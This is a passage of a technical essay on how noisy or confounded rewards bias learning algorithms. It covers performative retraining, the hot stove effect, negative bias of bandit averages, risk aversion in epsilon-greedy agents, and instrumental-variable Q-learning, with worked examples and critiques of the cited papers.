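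Their convergence condition uses three quantities. Let κ be the most that the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. Let L measure how strongly a change in the data can affect the gradient used in fitting, and let m measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most κL/m. If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point, a model that is the best fit to the data it generates. The ratio corresponds to |β| in the manager's problem. Perdomo and colleagues also give examples in which the condition doesn't hold and retraining doesn't converge.

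A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data it would produce itself. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define a second target, the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest loss when each model is judged on its own data. They show that stable models lie close to the performative optimum when the data respond only weakly to the model.

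With reward noise, the optimum of the measured quantity can be worse than the stable point. The manager's average observed reward under noise βa² is

θ*·s·a − (1/2 − β)·a²

At β = 0.3, the observed reward, r + b, is highest at a = 0.625s, where the manager actually loses 125% of the maximum profit she could have made. The stable point, a = 0.357s, earns 82% of that maximum. A learner with a detailed enough table finds the best policy for r + b, so it would choose a = 0.625s. At β = 0.5, the observed reward has no peak, and such a learner would raise the budget as far as it was allowed. The manager's formula, which is too simple to represent the noise, still has a fixed point at that β.

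*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the idea to Markov decision processes in which the deployed policy changes both the rewards and the transitions. Retraining is harder here because a tiny change in rewards can make the best policy jump from one action to another, as the monopolist's did. The paper adds a penalty that makes the solution change smoothly. If the penalty is strong enough relative to the environment's response, repeated retraining converges to a stable policy. But the penalty also changes the objective, so one strong enough for convergence may lead to a worse policy for the original task.

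### Self-fulfilling bias

So far, each loop that settled had only one resting point that a learner would plausibly reach. *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2023) describes a learner that can settle at any of several resting points. The learner faces a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the agent sees some information, chooses an option and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect what it sees next.

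In their example, a safe option has a known, constant average reward c, and a risky one has an average reward of g·v, where v is something the agent observes about each case and g is unknown. The agent chooses the risky option when v is above c/ĝ, where ĝ is its estimate of g. The reward noise is correlated with v. On a website, for example, v might be a visitor's age, which would be correlated with the noise if high consumer sentiment attracted older visitors and also made everyone click more.

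The agent learns about g only when it picks the risky option, so its own cutoff selects the data. In the long run, the estimate must satisfy

ĝ = g + Cov(v, ε | v > c/ĝ) / Var(v | v > c/ĝ)

The last term is the usual bias from correlated noise, calculated only from cases above the cutoff. If the average noise is a linear function of v, this term is the same for every cutoff and selection adds no further error. If the relation is curved, the bias depends on the cutoff, and the equation can have several solutions.

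Li, Luo and Zhang simulated such a case with c = 1, g = 15, v spread evenly between 0 and 1, and average noise that follows a cubic curve. An analyst with data on the risky option at every value of v would estimate 17. The learner's equation has solutions at 2, 5 and 10. Of 500 simulated learners that always chose the option that looked better, most ended near 2 or 10. So the bias under a fixed policy was upwards, but selection pushed the long-run estimate below the true value.

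A learner loses far more reward at one of these resting points than at the other. The best cutoff is 1/15, or about 0.07. A learner at 10 uses a cutoff of 0.1 and loses about 0.1% of the best possible reward. A learner at 2 refuses the risky option in half of all cases and loses about 19%. The environment and algorithm are the same in both cases, and chance in the early data can decide which point a learner reaches. Li, Luo and Zhang propose an algorithm that uses instruments to reach the true value instead.

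### Parameter drift in adaptive control

Control engineers studied runaway estimates decades ago. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs a machine. Suppose it tries to hold a quantity x at zero by applying a correction −Kx, and raises the gain K at the rate x² for as long as x is off target:

dx/dt = −Kx + d, dK/dt = x²

If the outside disturbance d is zero, x goes to zero and K stops growing. If d is constant at 1, x settles near 1/K but never reaches zero, so K keeps growing. After a long time t, K is roughly the cube root of 3t, which is 14 at t = 1,000 and 144 at t = 1,000,000. Meanwhile, x keeps getting closer to its target, so the controller seems to be improving.

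Real machines also have fast internal motions that the designer's model leaves out, and a high gain can make these unstable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, gave well-known counterexamples to the stability proofs of the time. Their machine behaved almost like the simple model the proofs assumed, apart from some fast, well-damped motions. In simulations, either a high-frequency command or a persistent disturbance destabilised the system. With the disturbance, the parameters drifted slowly before the system failed.

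Engineers responded with several remedies. A dead zone switches off adaptation while the error is small enough for the disturbance to explain it. In the example, ignoring any x below 0.1 stops K at about 10. Leakage changes the gain's rate of growth to x² − σK, which pulls the gain back towards zero. With σ = 0.001, K again stops at about 10. Persistent excitation means always varying the inputs enough for the data to separate the effect of each parameter, so that a small disturbance causes only a small error in the estimates. The variation must stay within the range where the model is accurate, because a high-frequency command was one of the causes of the controller's failure in the counterexamples.

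Leakage can also stop a runaway for the manager. If she reduces every new estimate by a fraction λ before using it, the slope falls from β to (1 − λ)β. When β = 1.1, a 20% reduction lowers the slope to 0.88, and the estimates settle at 1.67, nearly seven times the true value. When β = 0.5, a reduction of exactly one-third would bring her to the right answer, but she would have to know β to choose that fraction. A dead zone has a similar limitation. If she knew that the noise could explain a gap of 0.5 between expected and observed reward, she would have kept her original policy, which happened to be right, but she would also have kept a wrong policy if she had started with one and seen a gap of the same size.

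Persistent excitation carries over less well because it assumes that the disturbance is unrelated to the inputs the engineer varies, and the manager's noise changes with her budget. Varying the budget would give her evidence that the noise exists, but her formula would still attribute part of the noise to the ads. The engineer also has an accurate reading of x, which shows when an unstable machine is shaking, but the manager has no reading of her true reward.

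## Can noise that averages to zero still mislead the learner?

In the manager's problem, the errors in her records did not average to zero. Errors that average to zero for every action can also mislead a learner if it uses its results so far to decide what to try next. If two unfairly low marks make the student from the earlier example stop writing essays, her average for essays stays too low because she gets no more marks to correct it. If the first marks had been unfairly high, she would have kept writing essays, and the later marks would have brought her average down to its true level.

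### A bad first try

Suppose a risky action gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true mean reward is 0. A learner tries it once, and tries it again only if the first reward was +1. It then estimates the mean by averaging the rewards it received.

| First try | Second try | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1 |

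The expected estimate is ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = −0.25, although the true mean is 0.

Out of 1,000 such learners, about 500 stop after one loss and 500 try twice. Pooling the rewards from all 1,500 tries would still give an estimate close to 0. The bias arises because each learner averages only its own rewards, so a loss on the first try makes up its whole average, while a win on the first try makes up only half.

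The bias grows with the size of the noise. If the action's reward were +5 or −5, the expected estimate would be −1.25, and if the reward were always 0, there would be no bias. So when two actions have the same mean reward, the learner tends to rate the noisier one lower.

Now suppose the learner can also take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0, and keeps trying the risky one until its average falls below zero. The chance that it is still trying the risky action is 25% after 10 tries, 8% after 100 and 0.8% after 10,000. Every such learner eventually gives up. One that gives up after 99 tries has an estimate of −1/99, which is almost correct, but it still stops because its choice depends only on whether the estimate is below zero.

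### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. They suggested that people and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change because learning repeats whatever has succeeded. The usual explanation is a trait such as a dislike of uncertainty.

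Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that taking smaller samples after bad results is enough to cause the bias, even if the learner never stops trying the action altogether. He gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but still hires a few from another.

In his worked case, the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the final average is expected to be 2/12, or 0.17. If they average −1, it is expected to be −2/3. With k samples at first, then h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, the expected final average is

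−σ · √k · (h − l) / [ √(2π) · (k + l) · (k + h) ]

For k = 2, h = 10 and l = 1, the bias is −0.141 when σ = 1 and −0.705 when σ = 5. About 59% of learners end up with a negative average. The bias would be upward if the learner took more samples after a bad start than after a good one.

Denrell proves that the bias has the same direction for any reward distribution, provided a higher average in the first sample leads to a larger second sample. The direction is also the same for a learner that gives recent rewards more weight, as Q-learning does with a constant learning rate. The bias disappears if the learner keeps sampling, but it can be large in the short run.

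A Bayesian learner that starts with a correct prior distribution and allows for the size of its sample does better, because its beliefs are right on average across all the means the prior allows. Most of these learners still end up too pessimistic. In Denrell's simulation of learners with a prior centred on 0 and the same sampling rule, 53% believed the mean was negative after the second round when the reward variance was 1, and 58% when it was 5. The optimists are fewer but have more data, so their stronger beliefs balance the average.

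### The bias of averages in a bandit

The same bias arises in bandit problems, where the agent sees only the reward of the option it picks. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that under two conditions the average reward of every option, measured at a fixed time, is expected to be at or below its true mean:

1. If the agent picks an option, it would also have picked it if that option's average had been higher, with the same number of tries.
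2. If the agent doesn't pick an option, that option's past rewards don't affect which of the others it picks.

The expected average of an option's observed rewards equals its true mean only if the number of times the agent picks that option doesn't depend on those rewards. In many common algorithms, it does. A greedy agent always picks the option with the highest average. An ε-greedy agent usually does the same but picks at random with a small probability ε. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms also use the averages, but add a bonus to options they have tried less often.

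Nie and colleagues simulated two options with true means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After 16 draws, they recorded a bias of −0.32 for the greedy agent, −0.29 for a UCB algorithm called lil' UCB, and −0.25 for ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. These errors are at least as large as the difference between the two true means. The greedy agent's bias was still −0.2 after 1,000 draws because the agent can permanently abandon an option. In long runs, the ε-greedy agent's bias essentially disappeared.

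Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias. If N is the number of times the agent tries an option,

bias = −Cov(average, N) / E[N]

In the example with +1 and −1, the covariance is 0.375 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, so the bias is again −0.25. It is negative because learners with higher averages tend to make more tries, which makes the covariance positive.

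The bias can change sign when someone uses the data to decide when to stop or which option to report. Suppose an analyst tests an option that succeeds half the time and stops at the first success. The expected average is then 0.69 instead of 0.5. Reporting only the best-looking of several options also biases the result upwards. Shin and colleagues call the work by Nie and colleagues misleading for practitioners because its result applies only to a fixed option at a fixed time. They prove that when lil' UCB stops by its own rule, its average for the option it reports as best is biased upwards.

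Both results can hold for the same learners. In the two-try example, the average estimate is −0.25, but every positive estimate is +1. An agent can therefore overestimate the reward of the action it currently prefers, even though its estimate for each action is too low when averaged over many runs.

Nie and colleagues also tested ways to correct the averages. One is to draw two samples at each step, use the first to decide what to try next and keep the second for estimation. The estimates are then unbiased, but they use only half the data, and in short runs their squared error was 1% to 35% larger than that of the plain averages. Another is inverse-probability weighting, which divides each reward by the probability that the agent would pick that option. This is also unbiased, but its squared error was 2.4 to 4 times as large. A likelihood method that accounts for the selection rule removed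 more than 80% of the bias and lowered the squared error, but it requires knowing the rule exactly and adding extra randomness to the agent's choices.

These are corrections for an analyst who wants accurate averages. They don't help an agent that goes on choosing by its uncorrected ones.

### Why ε-greedy comes to avoid risk

In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied how this bias affects the agent's choices. Their main theorem is that when an ε-greedy agent chooses between equally good actions, one of which has no noise, the probability that it picks the noiseless action approaches one over time. This happens even though the agent only compares averages and nobody programmed it to avoid risk.

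The theorem requires the exploration rate ε to fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. A rate of 1/t at step t meets both conditions. The rewards of the noisy actions must have continuous distributions that are symmetric around their mean, although the result also holds for rewards of +1 or −1.

For the proof, suppose the safe action always gives a reward of 0, and let X be the sum of all the rewards the agent has received from the risky action. The agent prefers the risky action when X is above zero and the safe one when X is below zero. X changes only when the agent takes the risky action, which happens with probability 1 − ε/2 when X is above zero and ε/2 when X is below zero. X therefore changes at nearly every step while it is positive, but only rarely while it is negative.

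Haupt and Narayanan look at the time since X last crossed zero, which tends to become very long. If X is above zero at a late step, the agent has tried the risky action at almost every step since that crossing, and the sum has stayed positive throughout. The chance that a symmetric random walk stays positive for n moves is about 1/√(πn), which is 5.6% for 100 moves, 0.6% for 10,000, and approaches zero as n grows. X is much more likely to stay below zero for a long time, because it rarely moves there. With ε = 1/t and two actions, an agent that starts out preferring the safe action can expect only about four random tries of the risky one in its first 1,000 steps, and about seven in its first million.

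If ε stays fixed at 0.02, the agent prefers the risky action only about 9% of the time in the long run. From here on, π is the probability that the agent picks the risky action. Each reward averages to zero, so X does too. The probability that X is above zero, multiplied by its average distance above, must therefore equal the probability that it is below, multiplied by its average distance below. These distances grow with the square root of the number of times the agent tries the risky action, so they are proportional to √π. At ε = 0.02, π is 0.99 when X is above zero and 0.01 when it is below, so the average distance above is about ten times the average distance below, which gives the 9% figure. As ε falls, this share falls towards zero, in line with the theorem.

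When the two actions have the same mean, avoiding the noisy one doesn't lower the agent's expected reward, but it may still matter to others. Haupt and Narayanan illustrate this with a hypothetical lender that turns away applicants with noisy credit histories, although they are as likely to repay as other applicants. If one action does have a higher mean, Haupt and Narayanan show that the probability of ε-greedy picking it approaches one over time.

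The learner can take a long time to settle on the better action. In one simulation in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), the safe action gave a reward of 0 and the risky one gave between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the agent still picked the safe action more than half the time.

Other simulations relax the theorem's conditions, with 100 runs each and ε = 1/t:

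- **Rewards not centred on zero.** The safe action paid 0.5 and the risky one paid between −1 and 2. The agent picked the safe action with high probability.
- **Asymmetric rewards.** The safe action paid 10 and the risky one had an exponential distribution, and the agent again strongly preferred the safe one. Haupt and Narayanan give the distribution a rate of 10, which would mean an average of only 0.1 and make the safe action simply better. They probably meant an average of 10, since they describe the two actions as equally good.
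- **No noiseless action.** Three actions had an average of 0 and ranges of ±0.25, ±0.5 and ±1. The agent picked the least noisy one most often and the noisiest one least often, but its preference did not approach certainty.

The last case is closest to most real problems, so a tendency to avoid noise is a more realistic expectation than total avoidance.

### Reweighting the rewards

The agent avoids risk because X moves much more above zero than below it. Haupt and Narayanan's first remedy makes the movements equal by dividing each reward by √π, where π is the probability that the agent would pick that action. When π is 0.01, the reward is multiplied by ten. The agent picks that action only about once in 100 steps, but multiplying the reward by ten multiplies its variance by 100, which offsets the rarity.

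Full inverse-probability weighting divides by π instead. This is the unbiased method from the previous discussion of averages. At each step, the agent picks the action with probability π and then counts its reward 1/π times, so the expected contribution is the true mean. (Strict unbiasedness requires dividing the total by the number of steps. Haupt and Narayanan divide by the number of tries, but this doesn't change whether the estimate is above or below zero.)

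In the simulation, an unbiased estimate made the agent seek risk rather than be neutral towards it, and the agent picked the risky action most of the time. This happens because dividing by π overcorrects the movements of X. When π is 0.01, one lucky reward of +1 adds 100 to the total. The agent then prefers the risky action, and each further reward moves the total by only about 1, so the total typically takes thousands of steps to get back down to zero. An unlucky reward subtracts 100, but while the total is below zero, the next few tries move it by just as much and can quickly undo the loss.

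The balance argument gives the size of the effect for each method. The table assumes ε = 0.02 and rewards with a variance of 1.

| Weight on each reward | Variance per step above zero | Variance per step below zero | Long-run chance of preferring the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 1/√π | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1/π | 1.01 | 100 | 91% |

Haupt and Narayanan prove that the square-root weights make the agent neutral when there are two actions, both with mean zero and one of them noiseless, and the agent explores enough. Both the 2022 and 2026 versions print the theorem's exploration rate as t^(1/2+κ), with κ between 0 and ½. This must be a misprint for t^(−1/2+κ), because the rate is a probability and the printed formula exceeds 1 from the second step onwards. A related proposition in the 2022 appendix includes the minus sign, and the simulations use t^(−0.49).

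The remedy is fragile. The simulated agent preferred the safe action again when Haupt and Narayanan either used the faster-falling rate of 1/t or added a third action that always gave a reward of −1.

Another weakness is that the effect of the weights depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose one action always gives a reward of −0.5 and another always gives −0.6, and the agent currently prefers the second. If it tries the better action with π = 0.01, it records −0.5/0.1 = −5. The better action now looks far worse, and further tries reinforce the mistake. Plain ε-greedy doesn't have this problem because adding a constant to every reward leaves its choices unchanged.

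### Adding an optimism bonus

The second remedy is to keep the plain average and add a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried, as UCB algorithms do:

average + ρ · √(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and ρ scales the bonus. If the agent stops trying an action, N stays the same while ln t keeps growing, so the bonus grows until the agent tries the action again.

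For example, an agent might try each action once and get 0 from the safe one and −1 from the risky one. With ρ = 2, it returns to the risky action on its sixth step, even without random exploration. With ρ = 0.02, the bonus would not make up for that loss until ln t exceeded 2,500, which will never happen in practice.

Haupt and Narayanan prove that the bonus makes the agent neutral for any number of equally good actions, provided ρ is large enough. In their simulations, the agent was roughly neutral with ρ = 2, even when no action was noiseless, but avoided risk with ρ = 0.02. They prove only that a large enough ρ exists, and a designer would have to choose a value that suits the size of the rewards. If every reward were 100 times larger, a bonus with ρ = 2 would be as ineffective as one with ρ = 0.02 was in the simulations.

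The bonus leaves the averages biased. The lil' UCB algorithm has such a bonus, and its averages in the 16-draw simulation were nearly as biased as the greedy agent's. But the agent no longer acts on the averages alone, so low early rewards don't make it abandon an action permanently. The bonus works because it leads the agent to try the action again, and the noise in those extra rewards averages to zero.

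## Does exploration remove the bias, and what do instruments add?

Trying a neglected action again helps when the noise averages to zero. If the noise has a bias, the extra tries only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. That is the only effect on a learner that keeps its estimates in a table. If the learner fits a formula, as the advertising manager does, exploring also changes the data used for the fit, which can move the estimate towards the truth or away from it.

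### Exploring when the action causes the error

The manager's reward noise averages βa², and until now she has followed the policy a = θs exactly. Suppose she now adds a random amount u each month, as likely to be positive as negative and unrelated to anything else:

a = θs + u

She regresses R + a²/2 on s·a as before, but with an intercept. (The random part raises the average noise by a constant, and without an intercept her formula would credit some of that constant to the ads.)

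Both quantities in the regression now have a part that comes from u:

s·a = θs² + su

βa² = βθ²s² + 2βθsu + βu²

When visitors change, the noise rises by βθ for each unit of s·a. When u changes, it rises by 2βθ, and the leftover u² is unrelated to either part of s·a. The regression averages the two rates. If q is the share of the variance of s·a that comes from u, her long-run estimate is

θ* + (1 + q)βθ

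The factor of 2 appears because random variation lets her measure how much one more unit of advertising changes the noise, which is the slope of βa², or 2βa. Under the old policy, she was measuring the noise per unit of advertising, which is βa.

With θ* = 0.25 and β = 0.3, the estimates settle at these values if she keeps q constant:

| Random share q | Slope of the loop | Learned θ | Share of optimum |
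|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.357 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.455 | 33% |
| close to 1 | close to 0.60 | about 0.625 | about −125% |

The last column leaves out the direct cost of varying the budget. As q approaches 1, she learns the corrupted objective more accurately and earns less as a result. Her learned value approaches θ*/(1 − 2β), the policy that a learner with a detailed table would choose.

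Random variation with variance τ² lowers her true reward by 0.5τ² a month but her observed reward by only 0.2τ², so the loss from exploring looks less than half as large as it is. Exploration also makes her estimates less likely to converge. Without it, they converge for any β below 1, but with q near 1 they converge only for β below about 0.5.

### Exploring when a hidden variable causes the error

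The same random budgets help if the noise depends on the number of visitors. In the earlier version of that case, the average noise was 0.03125s². Since u is unrelated to it, random variation dilutes the bias, and the estimate becomes

θ* + (1 − q) · 0.03125/θ

In the long run, she learns 0.342 with no random variation, 0.302 with q = 0.5 and 0.262 with q = 0.9. The true value is 0.25.

A simpler model shows how far this can go. Leave out visitors and costs, and let

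R = θa + ε, a = z + v, ε = v

with θ = 1. Here z is a planned budget that the manager draws at random. Her sales team then adds or removes an amount v according to how eager customers sound on the phone. Eager customers also buy more regardless of the ads, so v appears again as noise in the reward.

An ordinary regression of R on a gives

1 + Var(v) / [Var(z) + Var(v)]

If both variances are 1, the estimate is 1.5. Raising the variance of z to 9 lowers the estimate to 1.1, and raising it to 99 lowers the estimate to 1.01. The estimate never reaches 1 while the sales team keeps adjusting the budget. If the team stopped, v would disappear from the action and the estimate would be exactly 1, even though customers' moods would still affect sales.

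The manager can get the right answer without a larger variance if she records z and uses it as an instrument. The team's adjustments are unrelated to the plan, so when the plan rises by 1, the final budget and the reward each rise by 1 on average. The ratio of the reward's increase to the budget's is 1, the true θ.

Li and colleagues argue that exploration alone is insufficient when rewards are biased, because what the agent learns from exploring is biased too. This understates the problem for the manager whose ads cause the error, since exploring makes her worse off. With confounded noise, however, the claim does not always hold, because exploration shrinks the bias and removes it completely when the agent randomises the whole action.

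Li and colleagues also call exploration and instruments fundamentally distinct, but in the example the random plan z is both. Ordinary regression uses z only to spread out the data, while the instrumental method uses it to determine which part of the data to rely on. Li and colleagues themselves cite a study of dynamic pricing by Nambiar and colleagues in which the instruments come from randomised experiments.

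Using an instrument makes the estimate less precise. With 400 records and unit variances, the instrumental estimate has a standard error of 0.05, compared with 0.025 for the ordinary estimate, although the ordinary estimate is centred on 1.5. If the plan had a variance of only 0.01, the instrumental standard error would be about 0.5. Economists call an instrument weak when it barely moves the action.

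### Two-stage least squares

The standard way to use instruments is two-stage least squares. Della Vecchia and Basu (2023), in *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression*, illustrate it with an analyst who wants to know how the price of food affects sales. In their example, raising the price by one unit lowers sales by 1. But when a city holds a festival, restaurants raise their prices and still sell more. The analyst's records don't mention festivals, so she estimates the effect as −0.5 instead of −1.

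The cost of ingredients can serve as an instrument, because it affects prices but has nothing to do with festivals. She proceeds in two stages:

1. She regresses price on ingredient cost and uses the result to predict each day's price.
2. She regresses sales on the predicted prices instead of the actual ones.

The predicted prices contain only the variation that came from ingredient costs, so the festival mark-ups have dropped out. Her estimate is now −1.01.

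The method needs an instrument that is correlated with the price, is unrelated to the noise and affects sales only through the price. The analyst can check the first requirement in her data. She can't fully check the other two, because she never observes the noise. If ingredients also became more expensive during festivals, her corrected estimate would be wrong again, and she couldn't tell from the two regressions.

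With several features, she needs at least as many instruments as features, although a feature unrelated to the noise can be its own instrument. Della Vecchia and Basu also point out that the estimate has some bias in a finite sample and approaches the true value only as the data accumulate.

### IV-Q-learning

Li and colleagues build the two stages into Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning with features multiplies each correction by φ(s,a), which introduces the term E[εφ] into the equation for its limit. IV-Q-learning instead multiplies each correction by a prediction of φ(s,a) from the instruments.

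Let z now be the list of instruments and M a table of coefficients, so that Mz is the prediction. After each step the algorithm makes two updates:

M ← M + α₁ · [ φ(s,a) − Mz ] · zᵀ

w ← w + α₂ · Mz · [ R + γ · max w·φ(s′,·) − w·φ(s,a) ]

The first update carries out the first stage one observation at a time, moving the coefficients towards values that predict the features well. The second update is the usual Q-learning update with Mz in front of the bracket. The actual features stay inside the bracket, because the agent still needs the value of the action it took.

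The weights stop drifting when the average of the second update is zero. The noise now contributes E[ε·Mz] to that average, which is zero if the instruments are unrelated to the noise. The condition then reduces to the equation that Q-learning would solve with correct rewards.

Li and colleagues analyze a setting where one fixed policy collects all the data and the agent reads the improved policy off the weights. They mention that practical versions of Q-learning often update the data-collecting policy too, but without a guarantee of convergence, and they leave policy improvement to their actor-critic algorithm. Their result for IV-Q-learning therefore covers the bias under a fixed policy. The extra bias from the feedback loop doesn't arise, because the agent never acts on what it has learned while it is learning.

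The result depends on several conditions:

- **Unrelated to the noise.** The average of εz must be zero.
- **Relevant.** The instruments must predict every feature, and no feature's prediction may be a mere combination of the others.
- **Not redundant.** Each instrument must vary in a way that the others don't reproduce.
- **No separate effect on the next state.** Once the current state and action are known, the instrument must tell the agent nothing more about s′.

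As printed, the first condition requires the average of εz to be zero for every given state and action. This is too strong, because the list z usually includes a constant, and the condition would then make the average noise zero everywhere and leave no bias to correct. The argument requires only that the overall average of εz be zero.

The last condition matters only when actions affect the future. Suppose the manager uses a change in her website's search ranking as an instrument. If the better ranking also leads people to bookmark the site, next month's visitors will rise for a reason that this month's visitors and ads don't capture. The bracket includes the value of those future visitors, so the learner would credit them to whatever the ranking change had moved.

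Li and colleagues suggest earlier states and actions as possible instruments when shocks to the state are independent across periods. These require no extra data collection, but their correlation with current ones weakens as the lag grows. Using many of them to compensate can reintroduce some bias.

There is also a limit on the discount factor. For any error d in the weights, the algorithm needs

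γ² · E[ max (φ(s′,·)·d)² ] < E[ (Mz·d)² ]

by some margin. The left side measures how much of the error returns through the estimated value of the next state, and the right side measures how strongly the updates push it out. Ordinary Q-learning with features has a similar condition, with φ in place of Mz. Since Mz is only the part of φ that the instruments can predict, the right side is smaller and the condition is harder to meet. A weak instrument can therefore make the algorithm unstable as well as imprecise. Li and colleagues conclude that γ can't be arbitrarily close to 1 unless the instrument is strong and the data-collecting policy is close to the best one.

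### IV-actor-critic

The actor-critic version keeps the update for M and changes the critic in the same way:

w ← w + α₂ · Mz · [ R + γ · w·φ(s′,a′) − w·φ(s,a) ]

As before, a′ is the actor's next action. The actor then adjusts the parameters h of its policy π:

h ← h + α₃ · w·φ(s,a) · ∇ ln π(a|s)

The gradient ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and the critic's rating determines how far the actor moves in that direction. The observed reward doesn't appear in the actor's update, so Li and colleagues leave that update unchanged.

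This algorithm is subject to the loop, so the conditions on the instruments must hold under every policy the actor might adopt. An instrument that strongly affects the action under the first policy becomes useless if a later policy doesn't respond to it.

The critic must also learn quickly relative to the actor. Many analyses achieve this by making the actor's learning rate shrink faster than the critic's, which slows one of the two down. Li and colleagues let both rates shrink at the same speed but start the critic's at a high enough multiple of the actor's. If the learning rates fall as 1/k in the k-th update, the actor's and critic's errors both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

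Another strong assumption replaces the limit on γ. From any allowed policy, the critic's ratings must on average push the actor towards a single optimum. This excludes problems with several resting points, such as the earlier example of a safe and a risky option, where the bias is self-fulfilling.

### What the simulations found

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated delivery platform that chooses how strongly to reward its riders. The state s is the number of active users, and the true reward is sa − a². The next period's state is 0.5 + 0.4s + 0.2a plus a random shock. The agent's features are 1, s, a, sa, s² and a², which can represent the true values exactly.

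The starting policy was either close to the best one ("easy", with an average action of 0.6s) or further from it ("hard", 0.8s). Each algorithm had 10,000 steps. The third method, 2SLS-IPW, uses two-stage least squares to estimate the reward function from data gathered under the starting policy. It then evaluates other policies by reweighting those data according to how likely each policy would have been to produce them.

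The table shows results for s = 1, where the best action is 0.575 at γ = 0.85 and 0.593 at γ = 0.95. Each cell gives the bias in the estimated best action, the root-mean-square error (the typical size of the total error) and the coverage. Coverage is how often an algorithm's 95% confidence interval contained the best action, so it should be close to 95%.

| γ | Starting policy | IV-Q-learning | IV-actor-critic | 2SLS-IPW |
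|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | easy | −0.001; 0.017; 99% | −0.003; 0.026; 97% | −0.022; 0.080; 65% |
| 0.85 | hard | 0.004; 0.037; 97% | 0.001; 0.026; 97% | −0.001; 0.092; 74% |
| 0.95 | easy | 0.015; 0.050; 94% | 0.006; 0.068; 97% | −0.034; 0.082; 84% |
| 0.95 | hard | 0.050; 0.116; 72% | 0.018; 0.071; 96% | −0.021; 0.103; 89% |

IV-Q-learning did well except in the hard case with γ = 0.95. Its coverage there was between 65% and 74% across the three states tested, meaning that its confidence intervals missed the true value about three times in ten. IV-actor-critic's coverage stayed between 91% and 97% in every case. Li and colleagues attribute this to policy improvement, because as the actor's policy gets better, its data increasingly resemble the data the best policy would produce.

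The reweighting method had the largest errors in three of the four cases at s = 1. Its weights are products of many probability ratios, so a few sequences of actions can dominate the estimate.

Li and colleagues also had to rescale IV-Q-learning's updates, with a matrix they had estimated beforehand, for the algorithm to converge in 10,000 steps. They report that without the rescaling it would have needed a very high initial learning rate (500, for example) and about 400,000 steps.

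### Where an uncorrected learner would have ended up

The comparison includes no ordinary Q-learning or actor-critic agent, and 2SLS-IPW also uses the instruments, so the results don't show how much the instruments contributed. But the published parameters are enough to calculate what an uncorrected learner would converge to.

In the simulation, the action is the sum of two parts, a = a₁ + a₂. The first part contains the policy's average action m(s) and half of its random variance, and a₂ contains the other half of the variance. The noise is 0.8a₂² plus an unrelated error. This noise doesn't depend on a₁, so a₁ and its combinations with s can serve as instruments.

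If the total action is above or below m(s) by some amount e, half of e comes from a₂ on average. The average of a₂² is then e²/4 + 0.04, which makes the reward bias

b(s,a) = 0.2 · (a − m(s))² + 0.032

So the noise favours departures from the policy's average in either direction. An ordinary Q-learning agent with the same features can represent r + b exactly, and if it converges, it learns the best policy for r + b. The next table compares the error in that policy at s = 1 with the total error of IV-Q-learning.

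| γ | Starting policy | Uncorrected Q-learning, error in the limit | IV-Q-learning, root-mean-square error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | easy | −0.006 | 0.017 |
| 0.85 | hard | −0.051 | 0.037 |
| 0.95 | easy | −0.002 | 0.050 |
| 0.95 | hard | −0.046 | 0.116 |

In the easy cases there was almost nothing to correct, because the starting policy was already near the optimum and the bias is nearly flat around that policy's average. Only in the hard case with γ = 0.85 was IV-Q-learning's total error smaller than the uncorrected learner's limit. This comparison favors the uncorrected learner, because the limit leaves out the random error it would have after 10,000 steps. With more data, IV-Q-learning's error should keep shrinking, while the uncorrected learner's would stay near the limit in the table.

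The actor-critic results are even weaker evidence about whether the instruments help. Under every policy the actor can adopt, the average noise is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 in every state, because the amount of randomness is fixed. The policy with the highest observed reward is therefore also the one with the highest true reward. The critic would overrate actions far from m(s), but equally on both sides, so the errors would cancel in the actor's update. An ordinary actor-critic agent would have the same limiting policy without instruments. IV-actor-critic's good results show that the correction did little harm here, but they can't show that it removed a bias from the policy.

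Li and colleagues also apply IV-Q-learning to 5,666 share buybacks by 1,195 American firms between 1996 and 2020. The reward is the abnormal return on a firm's shares in the five days around its earnings announcement. The instrument is whether the firm would have narrowly missed analysts' earnings forecast without the buyback, which gives managers a reason to buy. Under the learned policy, firms would buy back 3.4% of their market value on average, compared with the 1.5% they actually bought back.

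They describe the gap as reinforcement bias, but they compare the learned policy with what firms did rather than with the output of ordinary Q-learning. Firms could buy back less for many reasons, such as taxes or a shortage of cash. The instrument may also be invalid, because investors who see through the buyback may react to the missed forecast itself, and that reaction would be part of the reward noise.

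### Why no random part of the budget is a valid instrument

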